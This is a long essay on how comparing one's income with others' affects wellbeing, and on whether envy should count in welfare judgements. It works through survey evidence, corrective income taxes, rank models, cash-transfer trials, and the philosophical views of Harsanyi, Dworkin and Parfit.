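*Who Compares to Whom?* (Clark and Senik 2009) used a 2006–07 survey that directly asked about 19,000 people in paid work in 18 European countries whose income they would be most likely to compare with their own. Some 36% said colleagues, 15% friends, 6% family members and 7% others, while another 36% said they didn't compare. Neighbours weren't an option, so the survey can't show how many people would have chosen them. In German surveys that did include neighbours, Goerke and Pannenberg (2015) found that respondents were least likely to compare their income with that of neighbours and parents.

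Whom people compare themselves with depends on where they live and what they do. Knight and Song (2006) found that two-thirds of respondents in a survey of Chinese households compared themselves mainly with people in their own village. A village is thus a plausible reference group for the Kenyan trials, but a district of 150,000 Americans is probably a poor one. Among the Europeans, self-employed people were less likely than employees to compare themselves with colleagues, and people who socialized often were more likely to compare themselves with friends.

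Choosing the wrong comparison group can bias the estimate of b₁. Suppose again that b₁ is 0.2 and b₂ is 0.4, and that people compare themselves with colleagues, but the researcher knows only what their neighbours earn. Suppose also that, among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earn 1% more have colleagues who earn 0.3% more. The researcher will find a coefficient of −0.12 on neighbours' income (0.3 × −0.4), whereas the coefficient on colleagues' income would have been −0.4. The coefficient on own income is still 0.6, so adding the two gives an estimate for b₁ of 0.48, more than twice the true value. The researcher will wrongly conclude that comparison matters little and that general growth does people a lot of good.

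A researcher can also make the opposite error and attribute to comparison an effect that has another cause. For example, neighbours' income might affect Alice through rents or parks even if she compares herself only with her colleagues.

Choosing the right comparison group is difficult partly because people can change whom they compare themselves with. Ifcher and colleagues describe an experiment by McBride (2010) in which participants played a penny-matching game against a computer, some with better odds than others. When they learned only the average payment of all the other players, a higher average made them less satisfied. When they learned the average for each type of player, only the average for players with the same odds affected their satisfaction. They seem to have compared themselves with the most similar people they had information about.

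After Bob's rise, Alice might similarly start comparing herself with a colleague who earns 40,000. Her satisfaction would recover, and a study that kept Bob as her reference group would find that his income had little effect on her.

Clark and Senik also looked at how important it was to people to compare their income with others'. A quarter of respondents said it was not at all important, and 28% chose one of the top three of seven categories. Those who said "very important" were 0.55 points less happy, on a scale from 0 to 10, than otherwise similar people who said "not at all". The same regression predicts a gap of this size between two people when one has ten times the other's household income.

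Unhappy people may compare more to explain or justify their unhappiness, as Clark and Senik point out, so this link doesn't measure how much comparing lowers happiness. The link was weaker for people with above-median incomes, as we would expect if comparison hurts people who come off worse. People who compared themselves with colleagues were 0.13 points happier than those who compared themselves with friends. They may have seen colleagues' pay as a hopeful sign for their own, or their colleagues may have been poorer than their friends. The survey had no data on what colleagues or friends earned.

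### Does Alice feel worse, or does she use the scale differently?

A survey answer can fall even if nothing has got worse for the person who gives it. Suppose that Alice answers by placing her life between the worst and the best lives she can imagine for herself. If w is how well her life is going, L the worst life she has in mind and H the best, her answer is

R = 10 · (w − L)/(H − L)

If w is 60, L is 0 and H is 100, she answers 6. She then sees from Bob's rise how well someone like her could live, and H, her idea of the best life, goes up to 120. She now answers 5, although w is still 60. She would also have answered 5 if H had stayed at 100 and w had fallen to 50. A regression on her answers can't distinguish the two cases, so b₂ will include both real losses and changes in how people use the scale.

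The danger is greatest with questions such as the ladder of life, which asks people to think of the best possible life for them. It is smaller if the question is whether Alice feels irritable right now.

One solution is to look at outcomes that don't depend on how people define "happy". If Alice had only changed what she means by the word, Bob's income should not affect how often she argues with her husband about money. Luttmer had data on behaviour as well as several measures of wellbeing, and concluded that changes in how people define happiness didn't explain his result. But behaviour can be ambiguous too, since couples might argue more about money in an area where rents are rising, whether or not they compare themselves with anyone.

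Choices are another source of evidence. Bottan and Perez-Truglia studied 1,080 senior medical students in the United States who were choosing where to do their residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. A student who picks a rich city also picks a lower relative income. The researchers combined the students' choices with their beliefs about each place, and gave some students extra information about those places. They concluded that students care about relative income, and that single students differ from those with partners. This method doesn't rely on ratings from 0 to 10. But choices show what people want, which isn't always what would make them feel better. A single student might also care about relative income because it affects whom she can date.

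Brain scans don't depend on a rating scale. Fliessbach and colleagues (2007) paid pairs of people for the same task while scanning them, and found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, depended partly on what the other person earned. This makes it hard to argue that comparison effects come only from how people fill in questionnaires, though it doesn't measure how much worse anyone's month or year was.

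The points experiment also suggests that comparison changes how people feel and not just how they use the answer scale, because they had little time to revise what they meant by "cheerful". After the mood items, Ifcher and colleagues asked ten further questions on topics such as feeling competent and cared for, and the partner's points had no effect on the answers. If learning about the partner had made people use answer scales more harshly in general, those answers should have dropped too. The evidence that comparison can really worsen short-lived feelings is therefore fairly good.

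Life satisfaction over several years is harder to measure, and researchers have two main methods for it. One is anchoring vignettes, in which they ask Alice to rate the lives of invented people as well as her own. Suppose she gave an invented person, Carol, a 5 before Bob's rise. If only Alice's idea of the best life has changed, from 100 to 120, her rating of Carol should fall to about 4.2, and the researchers can correct her rating of her own life accordingly.

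The method works less well for comparison effects than for most other subjects. If Carol earns 40,000 and everyone around her has got richer, Alice may think that Carol is worse off than before. Alice's lower rating of Carol would then reflect the effect the researchers are trying to measure, and correcting for it would remove a real loss from the results.

The other method relies on memory. Suppose Alice answered 6 last year and answers 5 today. Researchers can ask her to rate last year again, using the scale as she understands it now. If she also gives last year a 5, she doesn't think her life has got worse, and her use of the scale has probably changed. If she still gives last year a 6, she thinks her life has got worse.

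Prati and Senik (2025), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, applied this idea to American surveys in which people rated both their current and past lives. After correcting for changes in how people used the scale, they found that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, roughly in line with GDP. If they are right, much of the Easterlin paradox comes from the way people answer, which leaves less for comparison to explain.

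The correction depends on people remembering the past accurately. Someone who believes that life generally improves may remember the past as worse than it was, and the method would count the difference as a rise in wellbeing. The method also hasn't shown why life satisfaction fell in Kenya when no other measure did. We would expect that result if neighbours' new wealth had changed people's idea of a good life without making their days any worse, and equally if people had thought about how their lives were going and become dissatisfied.

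With life satisfaction, it isn't obvious that the two explanations are always different. Suppose Alice's days are as pleasant as last year, but she has seen Bob's new kitchen, now has a higher standard for a good life, and reports lower life satisfaction. If we ask whether her life is worse than it was and she says no, only her use of the scale has changed. But if she says she used to be content with her life and no longer is, the higher standard has made her less satisfied, which is what the life-satisfaction question was meant to measure.

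## Scoring the loss on a subjective-wellbeing account

On a subjective-wellbeing account, if Bob's gain makes Alice feel worse or less satisfied with her life, her welfare falls by the same amount, whatever the cause. A drop of a tenth of a point from envying his boat counts the same as an equal drop from her child missing a university place.

### When Alice's days and her judgement disagree

The score depends on which kind of subjective wellbeing we count. Suppose Alice's life satisfaction falls from 6 to 5 for a year, while she still has only two unpleasant hours a day. If her welfare consists in life satisfaction, she has lost one point for one year, which economists call one WELLBY, but if it consists in how she feels from moment to moment, she has lost nothing.

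This difference is large in money terms. Layard and De Neve (2023), in the *Income* chapter of their wellbeing textbook, suggest as a benchmark that each unit of log income adds 0.3 points of life satisfaction. For someone on 30,000 dollars a year, an extra dollar then adds 0.3/30,000 of a point, so one WELLBY is worth about 100,000 dollars. A government using this value would count Alice's bad year as a loss of roughly 100,000 dollars or as no loss at all.

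The Kenyan cash transfers raised the same problem, since life satisfaction was the only measure of neighbours' wellbeing that clearly fell. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2018) asked how to interpret this and didn't claim to know. The neighbours' feelings may have worsened slightly without the study detecting it, but a defender of the feelings version has no clear loss to count.

Others' gains can also make people feel worse. Berk Özler, an economist at the World Bank, describes a trial in Malawi that gave cash to some eligible teenage girls and not to others nearby. The girls who missed out reported more distress on a questionnaire that screens for anxiety, depression and social withdrawal. Their added distress was enough to cancel the recipients' psychological gains across the area, though both effects faded quickly after the payments stopped. The calculations below use life satisfaction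 because most of the estimates do, and they could overstate Alice's loss if only her feelings matter.

### Bob's gain and Alice's loss

This example uses the standard equation, W = b₁ · ln(y) + b₂ · ln(y/y\*), with illustrative values of 0.4 for b₁ and 0.6 for b₂. Alice and Bob both start at 40,000 and compare themselves only with each other.

| What happens | Bob | Alice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
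| Only Bob's income rises by half | +0.405 | −0.243 | +0.162 |
| Both incomes rise by half | +0.162 | +0.162 | +0.324 |

When only Bob's income rises by half, he gains ln(1.5), or 0.405 points, and Alice loses 0.6 × 0.405, or 0.243, which cancels 60% of his gain. Of his 0.405 points, 0.162 come from having more money and 0.243 from getting ahead of her, the same amount she loses by falling behind. Clark and colleagues call status a zero-sum game for this reason. If both incomes rise by half, neither gets ahead, and each gains only 0.162.

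The total for Bob's pay rise is positive only because the equation includes an assumed benefit to him from being ahead. If he gets nothing from being ahead, as the experiment with two or ten points suggests, he gains only 0.162 while Alice still loses 0.243, so his rise leaves them worse off by 0.081 in total. Raising both incomes would still be an improvement.

If Bob is only one of many people in Alice's reference group, his pay rise harms her less, but he is probably in other people's groups as well. Suppose ten neighbours each compare themselves with ten people, including Bob, and everyone earns 40,000. His rise increases each group's average by 5% and lowers each neighbour's wellbeing by about 0.029 points, or 0.29 in total. For small pay rises, the total loss is almost the same whether one neighbour bears all of it or ten share it.

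### A tax equal to the harm

When Bob decides whether to work an extra hour, he probably considers his pay and his free time but not Alice. Economists call her loss an externality, a harm that one person's choice does to others, and their usual remedy is a tax equal to that harm. Suppose each extra unit Bob consumes hurts everyone else, in total, as much as losing g units of their own consumption. He gains 1 and they lose g, so the net gain is 1 − g. If a tax takes a share t of his extra earnings, he keeps 1 − t, which equals the net gain when t = g.

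Suppose g is 0.6, the extra hour pays 20, and Bob values the free time at 10. Without a tax, he works. The others lose the equivalent of 12 (0.6 × 20), so the net benefit is 8, which is less than his free time is worth to him. With a 60% tax he would keep 8, so he goes home. If he valued the free time at 5, he would work despite the tax, and the extra hour would be worthwhile.

Layard (2006), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, derives the same result for n identical people who each earn 1 per hour. Each person's wellbeing is u(y − aȳ, h), where ȳ is average income, h is hours of work and a measures how much others' income hurts. One person's extra hour raises the average by 1/n, which costs each of the n people the equivalent of a/n, or a in total. Write u₁ for the value of a little more income and u₂ for the value of a little more work, which is negative. The best number of hours for everyone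 satisfies

u₁(1 − a) + u₂ = 0

Someone who pays tax at rate t will work until

u₁(1 − t) + u₂ = 0

The two conditions are the same when t = a. Layard and De Neve derive the tax for the logarithmic equation, where the rate is b₂/(b₁ + b₂), or 0.6 with the values above. In their version the government returns the revenue to everyone in equal sums.

Layard concludes that taxes should be higher than they would be if people made no comparisons, not that they should be higher than they are now. If Layard is right, people would work too much without a tax on earnings, and the tax becomes a distortion only above the rate that corrects for this. Economists usually treat any tax on earnings as a distortion that makes people work too little.

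The argument holds only if people compare their incomes more than their free time. If Alice minded Bob's long holidays as much as his money, a tax that encouraged him to work less would only change what she minded. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) shows the difference with two hypothetical choices. Most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would choose four weeks of holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one.

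Frank compares the result to an arms race, in which families work longer for bigger houses and end up with less free time and the same relative position. He notes that the median new American house grew from less than 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001. He attributes much of this growth to spending by top earners, which raised the standard for people just below them, whose spending then raised it for the next group down. People might also have bought bigger houses because they like space, so the increase alone doesn't show how much they wasted.

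Frank prefers a tax on consumption. In an excerpt on NYU Stern's *Research Scholar Robert Frank argues in favor of a consumption tax* (2015), he proposes a rate that starts low and rises with a person's spending. Bob could avoid much of the tax by saving his pay rise instead of buying a boat, and then Alice would not see him with one. But if she minds his salary itself, his saving would help her less.

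### How high would the tax be?

Layard and De Neve report estimates for four countries, comparing people with others of similar age and the same gender and region. Dividing the effect of others' income by the effect of a person's own income gives the tax rate that the simple model implies.

| Country | Effect of own income | Effect of others' income | Implied tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.31 | −0.19 | 61% |
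| Germany | 0.26 | −0.25 | 96% |
| Australia | 0.16 | −0.17 | 106% |
| Britain | 0.16 | −0.23 | 144% |

A rate above 100% would mean that Bob's extra income does more harm to others than good to him, and that growth shared by everyone makes people less satisfied. The simple model rules this out by assuming that own income matters more than others' income. The estimates are also imprecise. The standard error on the British figure for others' income is 0.07, so even ignoring the uncertainty about own income, the data fit any rate from about 60% to 230%.

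When Layard and De Neve follow the same people over time, the implied German tax rate falls to 63%, and the estimated harm from others' income disappears in Australia. They caution that these estimates may not be better than the earlier ones, because others' income hardly changes in these data except for people who move to a new region. The case for some corrective tax is much stronger than the case for any particular rate.

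Fuller models can change the result in either direction. Slack and Ulph (2018), in *Subjective well-being, consumption comparisons, and optimal income taxation*, let people differ in how much they can earn and find that a tax cut can lower the wellbeing of low-productivity workers. When the tax rate falls by one percentage point, someone who earns 2,000 a year keeps 20 more, while people on 60,000 keep 600 more. The low earner then compares herself with a higher average. By contrast, *Status preferences and optimal corrective taxes* considers status that depends on effort as well as income. The best tax is then lower than Layard's, and it might be right to subsidise extra work.

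### Would people accept envy as a reason to redistribute?

Weinzierl (2016), in *A Welfarist Role for Nonwelfarist Rules*, asked about 750 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk about cases like Alice's, dividing them among seven versions of the question. In the basic version, the poorer of two people has 5,000 in the first situation and 6,000 in the second, while the richer has 10,000 and 16,000. Respondents also saw each person's wellbeing. The poorer person's is 120 in the first situation and 110 in the second, because the gap is wider, while the richer person's is 160 and 166. Both people have more money in the second situation, but their total wellbeing is 276 rather than 280.

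Of those who saw this version, 54% preferred the unequal situation. The share rose to 63% when the description named envy as the cause, but the samples were so small that the difference was only marginally significant. When Weinzierl changed the numbers so that the unequal situation also had the higher total, 73% chose it. The gap between 73% and 54% suggests that total wellbeing was decisive for only about a fifth of respondents.

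The majority wasn't very stable. When respondents started from the more equal situation and considered a policy that would make both people richer but less equal, only 41% supported the change. Many people seem to dislike using envy as a reason to redistribute, but some of them dislike interfering with the existing situation even more.

Weinzierl suggests that people who care only about wellbeing might still reject envy as a reason. Giving in to envy could, for example, make people trust one another less a generation later, and a rule against doing so might prevent harm that nobody can calculate in advance. The answers fit this explanation, but they also fit people simply disapproving of envy.

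When critics say the tax panders to envy, Layard replies that they don't seem to mind pandering to greed. He would like to educate people out of both, and in the meantime set taxes for people as they are. Frank replies that taxing the harm from comparison no more endorses envy than charging factories for pollution endorses pollution. He adds that families often have a practical reason to keep up, since they may have to match their neighbours' spending on housing to get their children into a decent school.

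On a subjective-wellbeing account, the public's disapproval doesn't make Alice's loss smaller. It could still affect the choice of policy, because people may resent paying a tax they think rewards envy, and that resentment lowers wellbeing too.

### If wellbeing depends on rank

So far Alice's loss has depended on how much more Bob earns. She might instead care only about how many people are ahead of her. Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness*, measure a person's rank in a group of n people as

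R = (i − 1)/(n − 1)

where i − 1 is the number of people who earn less than she does. Someone who earns more than 30 of the other 40 people in her group therefore has a rank of 0.75.

If we give tied people the average of the ranks they share, Alice and Bob both start at 0.5. Bob's pay rise moves him to 1 and Alice to 0, so her loss cancels his whole gain. If Bob's income then goes from 60,000 to 600,000, neither score changes. If both starting incomes instead rise by half, Alice and Bob stay tied and neither gains anything.

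*The Model to Beat*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that if each person's wellbeing depends on income only through rank, and we judge a society by its total wellbeing, redistributing income can't raise that total. This is true even if people mind being below others more than they enjoy being above them, because redistribution doesn't change how many people hold each rank.

Other kinds of comparison lead to very different conclusions about redistribution. Suppose Bob now has 60,000 and Alice 40,000, a tax moves 5,000 from him to her, and neither changes how much they work.

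| How people compare | Change in total wellbeing |
|---|---|
| No comparison (b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0) | +0.031 |
| Being behind hurts and being ahead pleases (b₁ = 0.4, b₂ = 0.6) | +0.012 |
| Being behind hurts, being ahead gives nothing | +0.135 |
| Only rank matters | 0 |

The standard equation gives a smaller benefit from redistribution than an equation with no comparison, because Bob loses most of what Alice gains by catching up. So the argument for the corrective tax is about how much people work, and it doesn't show that comparison makes redistributing a fixed sum more beneficial. Comparison would have that effect if people disliked being behind but didn't enjoy being ahead, and the benefit would then be more than ten times as large as under the standard equation.

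Boyce and colleagues tested the rank model on 86,679 survey answers from about 12,000 British adults. Rank and income each predicted life satisfaction alone, but when the researchers included both, only rank did. They found the same when they ranked people within their region, their age group, or their gender and level of education, and average income in those groups explained nothing further.

However, rank and income are so closely related that the models differ little. With the same background characteristics in both, the model with rank explained 8.38% of the variation in satisfaction and the one with income explained 8.26%. *Status, Happiness, and Relative Income* (2007) argues that models that count how many people one outranks are inconsistent with the evidence, and Layard also reads the American data as favouring relative income over rank.

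A reader of the Overcoming Bias post made the more intuitive objection that it surely matters whether the people just above you earn twice as much as you or five dollars more. A pure rank model treats the two cases as the same.

Layard thinks the case for a corrective tax would be similar if people cared about rank. A rank race wastes effort, since nobody can move up without someone else moving down. But Keren (2025), in *Homo Economicus is also a social animal*, argues that a tax that leaves everyone's rank unchanged won't reduce their effort. If Bob works late only to out-earn Alice, and the tax takes 60% from both, he still has to work late to out-earn her. Keren sees this as an advantage, because governments could tax very high incomes without discouraging work. It also means the tax would do little to reduce the effort wasted in the race.

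### People who have learned to be content

Sen objects to judging lives by happiness mainly because people can adapt to deprivation. Someone who has been poor or oppressed all her life may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things, because constant disappointment would be unbearable. If she then reports being content, a subjective-wellbeing account seems to imply that she needs little help.

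Comparison makes the problem worse, because deprived people often live among others who are equally deprived. Suppose Dana earns 12,000 and so does everyone she knows, while Alice still earns 40,000. With b₁ = 0.4 and b₂ = 0.6, Alice's higher income gives her an advantage of 0.4 × ln(40/12), or about 0.48 points. If the average income in Alice's reference group rises above about 89,000, her loss from comparison exceeds this advantage. The account then implies that Alice is worse off than Dana, who earns less than a third as much.

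Layard replies that people adapt to some things more than others, and that policymakers should know which. People seem never to adapt to mental illness, and they adapt only partly to poverty. He thinks governments that ignored this would have to rely on officials' guesses about how they would feel in someone else's position.

There is good evidence that people do not fully adapt to poverty. As Layard and De Neve point out, most people who are richer or poorer than their neighbours have always been so. If people adapted fully, the two groups would be equally satisfied, but richer people are more satisfied in every country. A given percentage rise in income also adds about as much satisfaction in poor countries as in rich ones. An extra 1,000 would therefore add over three times as much to Dana's satisfaction as to Alice's, if nobody else's income changed.

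Some of Dana's apparent contentment might also come from how she uses the scale. If the best life she can imagine is modest, a defender of the account could say that the survey overstates her wellbeing.

None of this helps defenders of a subjective-wellbeing account if Dana really is content. The evidence on adaptation concerns averages, and Sen had in mind the people who have adapted most. Defenders can accept that Dana's life is going well for her and argue that her poverty is wrong for another reason, such as injustice. Someone who thinks her poverty makes her life worse despite her contentment needs a different account of welfare.

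### Poor families and their neighbours' resentment

Critics also object that the account makes a gain for a poor family count for less when its neighbours resent it. The Kenyan evidence made this a practical question for people who evaluate charities. Özler read the 2015 version of the study as finding losses to neighbours that were larger than the gains to recipients, though not all the losses were statistically significant. He thought that a comparison of all the eligible households in villages with and without the programme would probably have found no average benefit. (In the 2019 version the loss was smaller than the gain.)

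When GiveWell assessed GiveDirectly in 2018, it chose to look only at how the transfers affected neighbours' consumption, and concluded, very tentatively, that the overall effect was minimal. Özler publicly questioned its research, including its decision to put little weight on the Malawi trial and others. GiveWell replied that it was estimating the effects of GiveDirectly's own programme in Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda, and that transfers to schoolgirls in Malawi were less relevant.

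GiveWell used consumption partly for consistency, because it assessed other programmes, such as treating children for worms, the same way. It also wanted to avoid counting the same loss twice. If the transfers push up prices and a neighbour has to eat less, both her consumption and her life satisfaction fall, so adding the two would exaggerate the harm. GiveWell said it had no strong argument that consumption was the better measure of "true well-being", and hoped to revisit the question.

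On a subjective-wellbeing account, an evaluator can avoid the double counting simply by counting only wellbeing and treating consumption as one of its causes. But the evaluator would then need wellbeing data for every programme compared, including deworming. The choice of measure could easily affect which charity gets the money. Suppose a transfer raises a recipient's wellbeing by 1 point and lowers that of two neighbours by 0.3 each through resentment alone, while another programme with the same cost produces 0.5 points and no resentment. If we count everyone's wellbeing, the transfer scores 0.4 and the other programme is better. An evaluator who looks only at consumption would miss the neighbours' combined loss of 0.6 points.

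Defenders of the account can reply that it still counts the recipient's gain in full. The score is lower because other people have lost something, and in the Kenyan trial those people were equally poor and had just missed out on a very large sum. It would be odd to care about poor families' wellbeing and ignore it in the families that lost the lottery. Layard would also give extra weight to people whose wellbeing is low, so a gain to a very unhappy family could outweigh a somewhat larger loss to happier neighbours.

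The standard equation does go wrong when the neighbour is rich. If Bob earned 4,000 and Alice 40,000, and she compared herself only with him, the equation would still put her loss from a 50% rise in his income at 0.243 points, although she would remain far ahead of him. It is hard to believe that she would mind so much. If people lose wellbeing only from being behind, she loses nothing, and the objection applies only to neighbours who are about as poor as the recipient or poorer.

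An evaluator can often reduce the resentment by changing who gets the money. Özler imagines two nearly identical academics who joined a department in the same year. If the university suddenly promotes one of them, the other will wonder what he did wrong. If it publishes a points system and the other narrowly misses the threshold, he may still be hurt, but he can at least see why. Özler therefore argues against choosing recipients at random within a village, and suggests making payments gradually smaller for less poor households, so that a family just above the limit still gets something.

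By 2018 GiveDirectly was paying almost every household in the villages it chose in Kenya and Uganda. GiveWell thought this made psychological harm to neighbours less likely, and it later funded a follow-up study of how the transfers affect people who don't receive them. Taking neighbours' distress seriously can therefore lead to more families getting money.

Changing the programme won't help in every case. Suppose everyone in a village receives the same sum, and most villagers are upset because a minority family they despise has received it too. Their distress lowers total wellbeing on a subjective-wellbeing account, just as grief or hunger would. A defender of the account could still oppose excluding the family, since giving way to such hatred might encourage more of it. But if enough villagers were upset and there were no such long-term effects, total wellbeing would be higher without the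 family's payment.

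## Deciding whether envy and spite should count

The despised family is a problem for a desire-based account too. If most villagers want the family to go without, paying it frustrates their desire, even if they never find out. Likewise, if Alice wants Bob to have less, his rise to 60,000 makes her worse off on this account. Anyone who judges policies by adding up how far people get what they want would have to subtract her loss from his gain.

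The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most total welfare. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) recounts his example of a proposal to remove a minority because a prejudiced majority found even the knowledge of its presence very disagreeable. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that such cases are far-fetched because nobody's hatred is intense enough to outweigh the suffering of its victims.

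Chang answers that even mild hatred could outweigh the family's gain if enough people felt it. Suppose the payment does the family 10 units of good and each villager's hatred counts for 0.1 against it. The hatred of more than 100 villagers would then outweigh the family's gain. If we count hatred at a tenth of its strength, it takes more than 1,000 villagers. Discounting hatred therefore raises the number of villagers needed, but only giving it no weight solves the problem. Chang adds that prejudice could change the outcome of ordinary decisions, such as how many immigrants to admit.

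### Ignoring hostile wishes

In his 1977 essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi generally let people's own preferences decide what is good for them, except when those preferences were mistaken. He defined a person's "true" preferences as the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. Some of Alice's ill will might disappear under those conditions. If she learned that Bob was spending his pay rise on his mother's care, she might stop wanting him to lose it.

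Harsanyi accepted that other hostile preferences would survive any amount of information, and he excluded these separately. He named sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, we care about satisfying other people's preferences at all because we feel goodwill and sympathy towards them. Goodwill towards Alice gives us a reason to help her get what she wants, but it can't oblige us to help her hurt Bob out of ill will. She remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of her personality gets no say in what counts as good for society. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell later drew on this argument in asking how AI systems should treat such preferences.)

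This exclusion applies to the social total. Harsanyi could agree that Bob's gain makes Alice worse off and still refuse to count her loss in that total. His argument therefore concerns what others owe Alice and doesn't settle whether she has been harmed.

The exclusion also doesn't follow from Harsanyi's best-known argument for adding up welfare. He asks us to choose between two societies as if we had an equal chance of being anyone in them, with that person's tastes and psychological make-up. Someone who chooses this way might turn out to be Alice, with her envy. In the basic version of Weinzierl's survey, average wellbeing was 140 in the more equal situation and 138 in the less equal one. The formula behind these numbers includes a parameter for the strength of envy. With the parameter set to zero, the averages are 140.0 and 140.5, so ignoring envy reverses the choice. The equal-chance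 test gives us no reason to set it to zero, so we need the argument from goodwill to justify doing so.

Ignoring spite also conflicts slightly with one of Harsanyi's axioms, that A is morally better than B if at least one person prefers A and nobody prefers B. Suppose Bob has an old boat he would never miss, and Alice wants it scrapped purely out of spite. Nobody prefers to keep the boat, so the axiom implies that scrapping it is better, even though Alice's spite is supposed to count for nothing. Harsanyi could apply the axiom only to preferences that aren't hostile. He would seem to lose little by this, since the axiom is appealing mainly when the people it benefits want something for themselves.

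A bigger difficulty is deciding which preferences are hostile. Harsanyi mentions an earlier philosopher, Leonard Nelson, who thought we have to respect only people's legitimate interests, and regrets that Nelson gave no clear criterion for identifying them. Harsanyi's own list has a similar gap. If Alice says she wants to be among the better-off people on her street, she might be envious, ambitious, or worried about being outbid for a house.

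### Ignoring all wishes about what others get

Ronald Dworkin's rule counts personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and excludes external preferences, which are for how goods and opportunities go to other people. As The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy explains the rule, my wish to be rich counts, but my wish that someone else be poor does not. Because the rule depends only on what a preference is about, applying it doesn't require judging motives.

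The same person can have both kinds of preference. Chang quotes Dworkin's example of a white law school applicant who might favour excluding black applicants because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for them, which is an external one. Similarly, if Alice hopes Bob doesn't get a promotion they are both competing for, it may be only because she wants the job herself.

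Dworkin argued that utilitarianism appeals to us because it treats everyone's wishes equally, and that counting external preferences destroys this equality. Suppose a university has one place left, and Bob's child and Alice's child want it equally. Bob's child has two parents and four grandparents who all want him to have it, while Alice is her child's only living relative. If we count everyone's wishes equally, Bob's child wins by seven to two because more people care about him, even though he wants the place no more than Alice's child does. Dworkin's rule counts only the children's own wishes, so they tie at one each.

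Dworkin called this double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out external preferences is "undercounting", since the grandparents want the boy to succeed and the rule gives their wish no weight. Chang thinks Hart has a point, because counting the grandparents' wishes looks like double counting only if we have already decided that those wishes shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase to summarise his argument rather than make it. Chang still adopts the distinction between personal and external preferences, but for different reasons.

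Dworkin's later argument is stronger against the villagers than against Alice. A Nazi wants some people's preferences to count for less because of who those people are. Utilitarians count everyone's preferences equally, so they can't treat the Nazi's view as one more taste to satisfy without contradicting themselves. The same argument applies to villagers who think the minority family matters less than they do. But Alice may believe that Bob matters exactly as much as she does and still wish he earned less. Her wish doesn't contradict any principle of equality, and if she is an egalitarian, it might even follow from one.

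Dworkin's rule also excludes kind wishes, such as Alice's wish that a stranger recover from an illness, and even her wish that her own child get a university place. One reason to accept this is that kindness often favours some people over others. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people do, because he identifies with them more readily. He bears nobody malice, but if we count preferences like his and enough people have them, black applicants will do worse.

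Harsanyi later took a similar position. In 1977 he argued for excluding only antisocial preferences, but by 1992, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he wanted to exclude every external preference from the social total. This usually makes little difference to the people whom others wish well. The stranger's own wish to recover already counts once, and Alice's sympathy would only have added to it. But some external preferences are not about benefiting anyone in particular. If thousands of people want a school to honour a promise it made to a donor who has since died, and none of them gains personally, their wishes don't count under this rule. Eric Rakowski, whom Weinzierl quotes, thinks utilitarianism abandons its motivating idea if it ignores external preferences.

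### Counting only wishes about one's own life

A third approach changes what counts as welfare before adding it up. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined meeting a seriously ill stranger, feeling sympathy for him and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never meets him again or hears of it. If every fulfilled desire improved a person's life, the recovery would improve Parfit's, which is hard to believe. The obvious fix is to count only desires about one's own life. On that view, if Alice wants Bob to have less, his gain may disappoint her, but it doesn't directly reduce her welfare, because her desire is about his income.

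"One's own life" must cover more than one's body and bank account. As Harsanyi describes the proposal, which he also finds in James Griffin and T. M. Scanlon, it includes desires for the wellbeing of family and close friends but excludes desires about the distant future or remote parts of the universe. He calls the restriction sensible but doubts that we need it, since a sensible person gives such remote matters little priority anyway. That may be true of remote parts of the universe, but it doesn't help with envy, which people tend to feel towards those they know.

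Including family and friends creates a further problem. Suppose Bob is Alice's brother, and they have competed since childhood. If a desire for him to do well, when she loves him, is about her own life because their lives are so closely connected, then a desire for him to do badly, when she hates him, might be too. So Parfit's restriction deals with envy of strangers, but anyone who wants to exclude spite within families probably has to add something like Harsanyi's argument from goodwill.

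| What Alice wants | Harsanyi (1977) | Dworkin | Own life only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob to have less | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count, unless his life is closely bound up with hers |
| To be among the better-off | Counts, unless she is simply envious | Unclear | Counts |
| Her child to get a university place | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| A stranger to recover | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |

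The second row matters most for comparison effects. Alice can be among the better-off only if other people are worse off, so her desire is partly about them, but it is also about her own place in the world. Chang notes that Dworkin never defined a "good". If being ahead of Bob is a good that Alice enjoys, her preference for it is personal, and on a broad enough definition any external preference becomes personal. Chang suggests that Dworkin would need a narrow definition to separate personal from external preferences, perhaps one limited to sensory or physical experiences. But that definition would also exclude many things people reasonably want for themselves, such as respect at work.

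An envious person could therefore get around the rule by rewording her wish. We can often tell whether she has done so by considering cases in which only her position changes or only Bob's income does. Suppose Alice earns 40,000 and Bob's income falls from 600,000 to 60,000. This fulfils a wish for Bob to have less, but he is still ahead of her, so she is no closer to being among the better-off. Suppose instead that Alice moves to a town where most people earn 30,000. She is then among the better-off, although Bob has lost nothing. If she would welcome the move and not care about Bob's pay cut, her desire is about her own life.

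A desire for a high position that passes this test still gets no special weight, because the same desire counts for whoever Alice overtakes.

### The wish and the pain

All these rules are about what people want, and none of them shows that Alice's unhappiness doesn't matter. It seems consistent to say that her wish for Bob to have less has no claim on us, but that lying awake thinking about his boat is bad for her.

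The hostile wish and the pain can also occur separately. Alice might want Bob to have less, in the way she wants a rival football team to lose, but rarely think about it and feel hardly any pain. Or she might sincerely wish him well but, to her annoyance, still feel sick whenever he mentions his salary.

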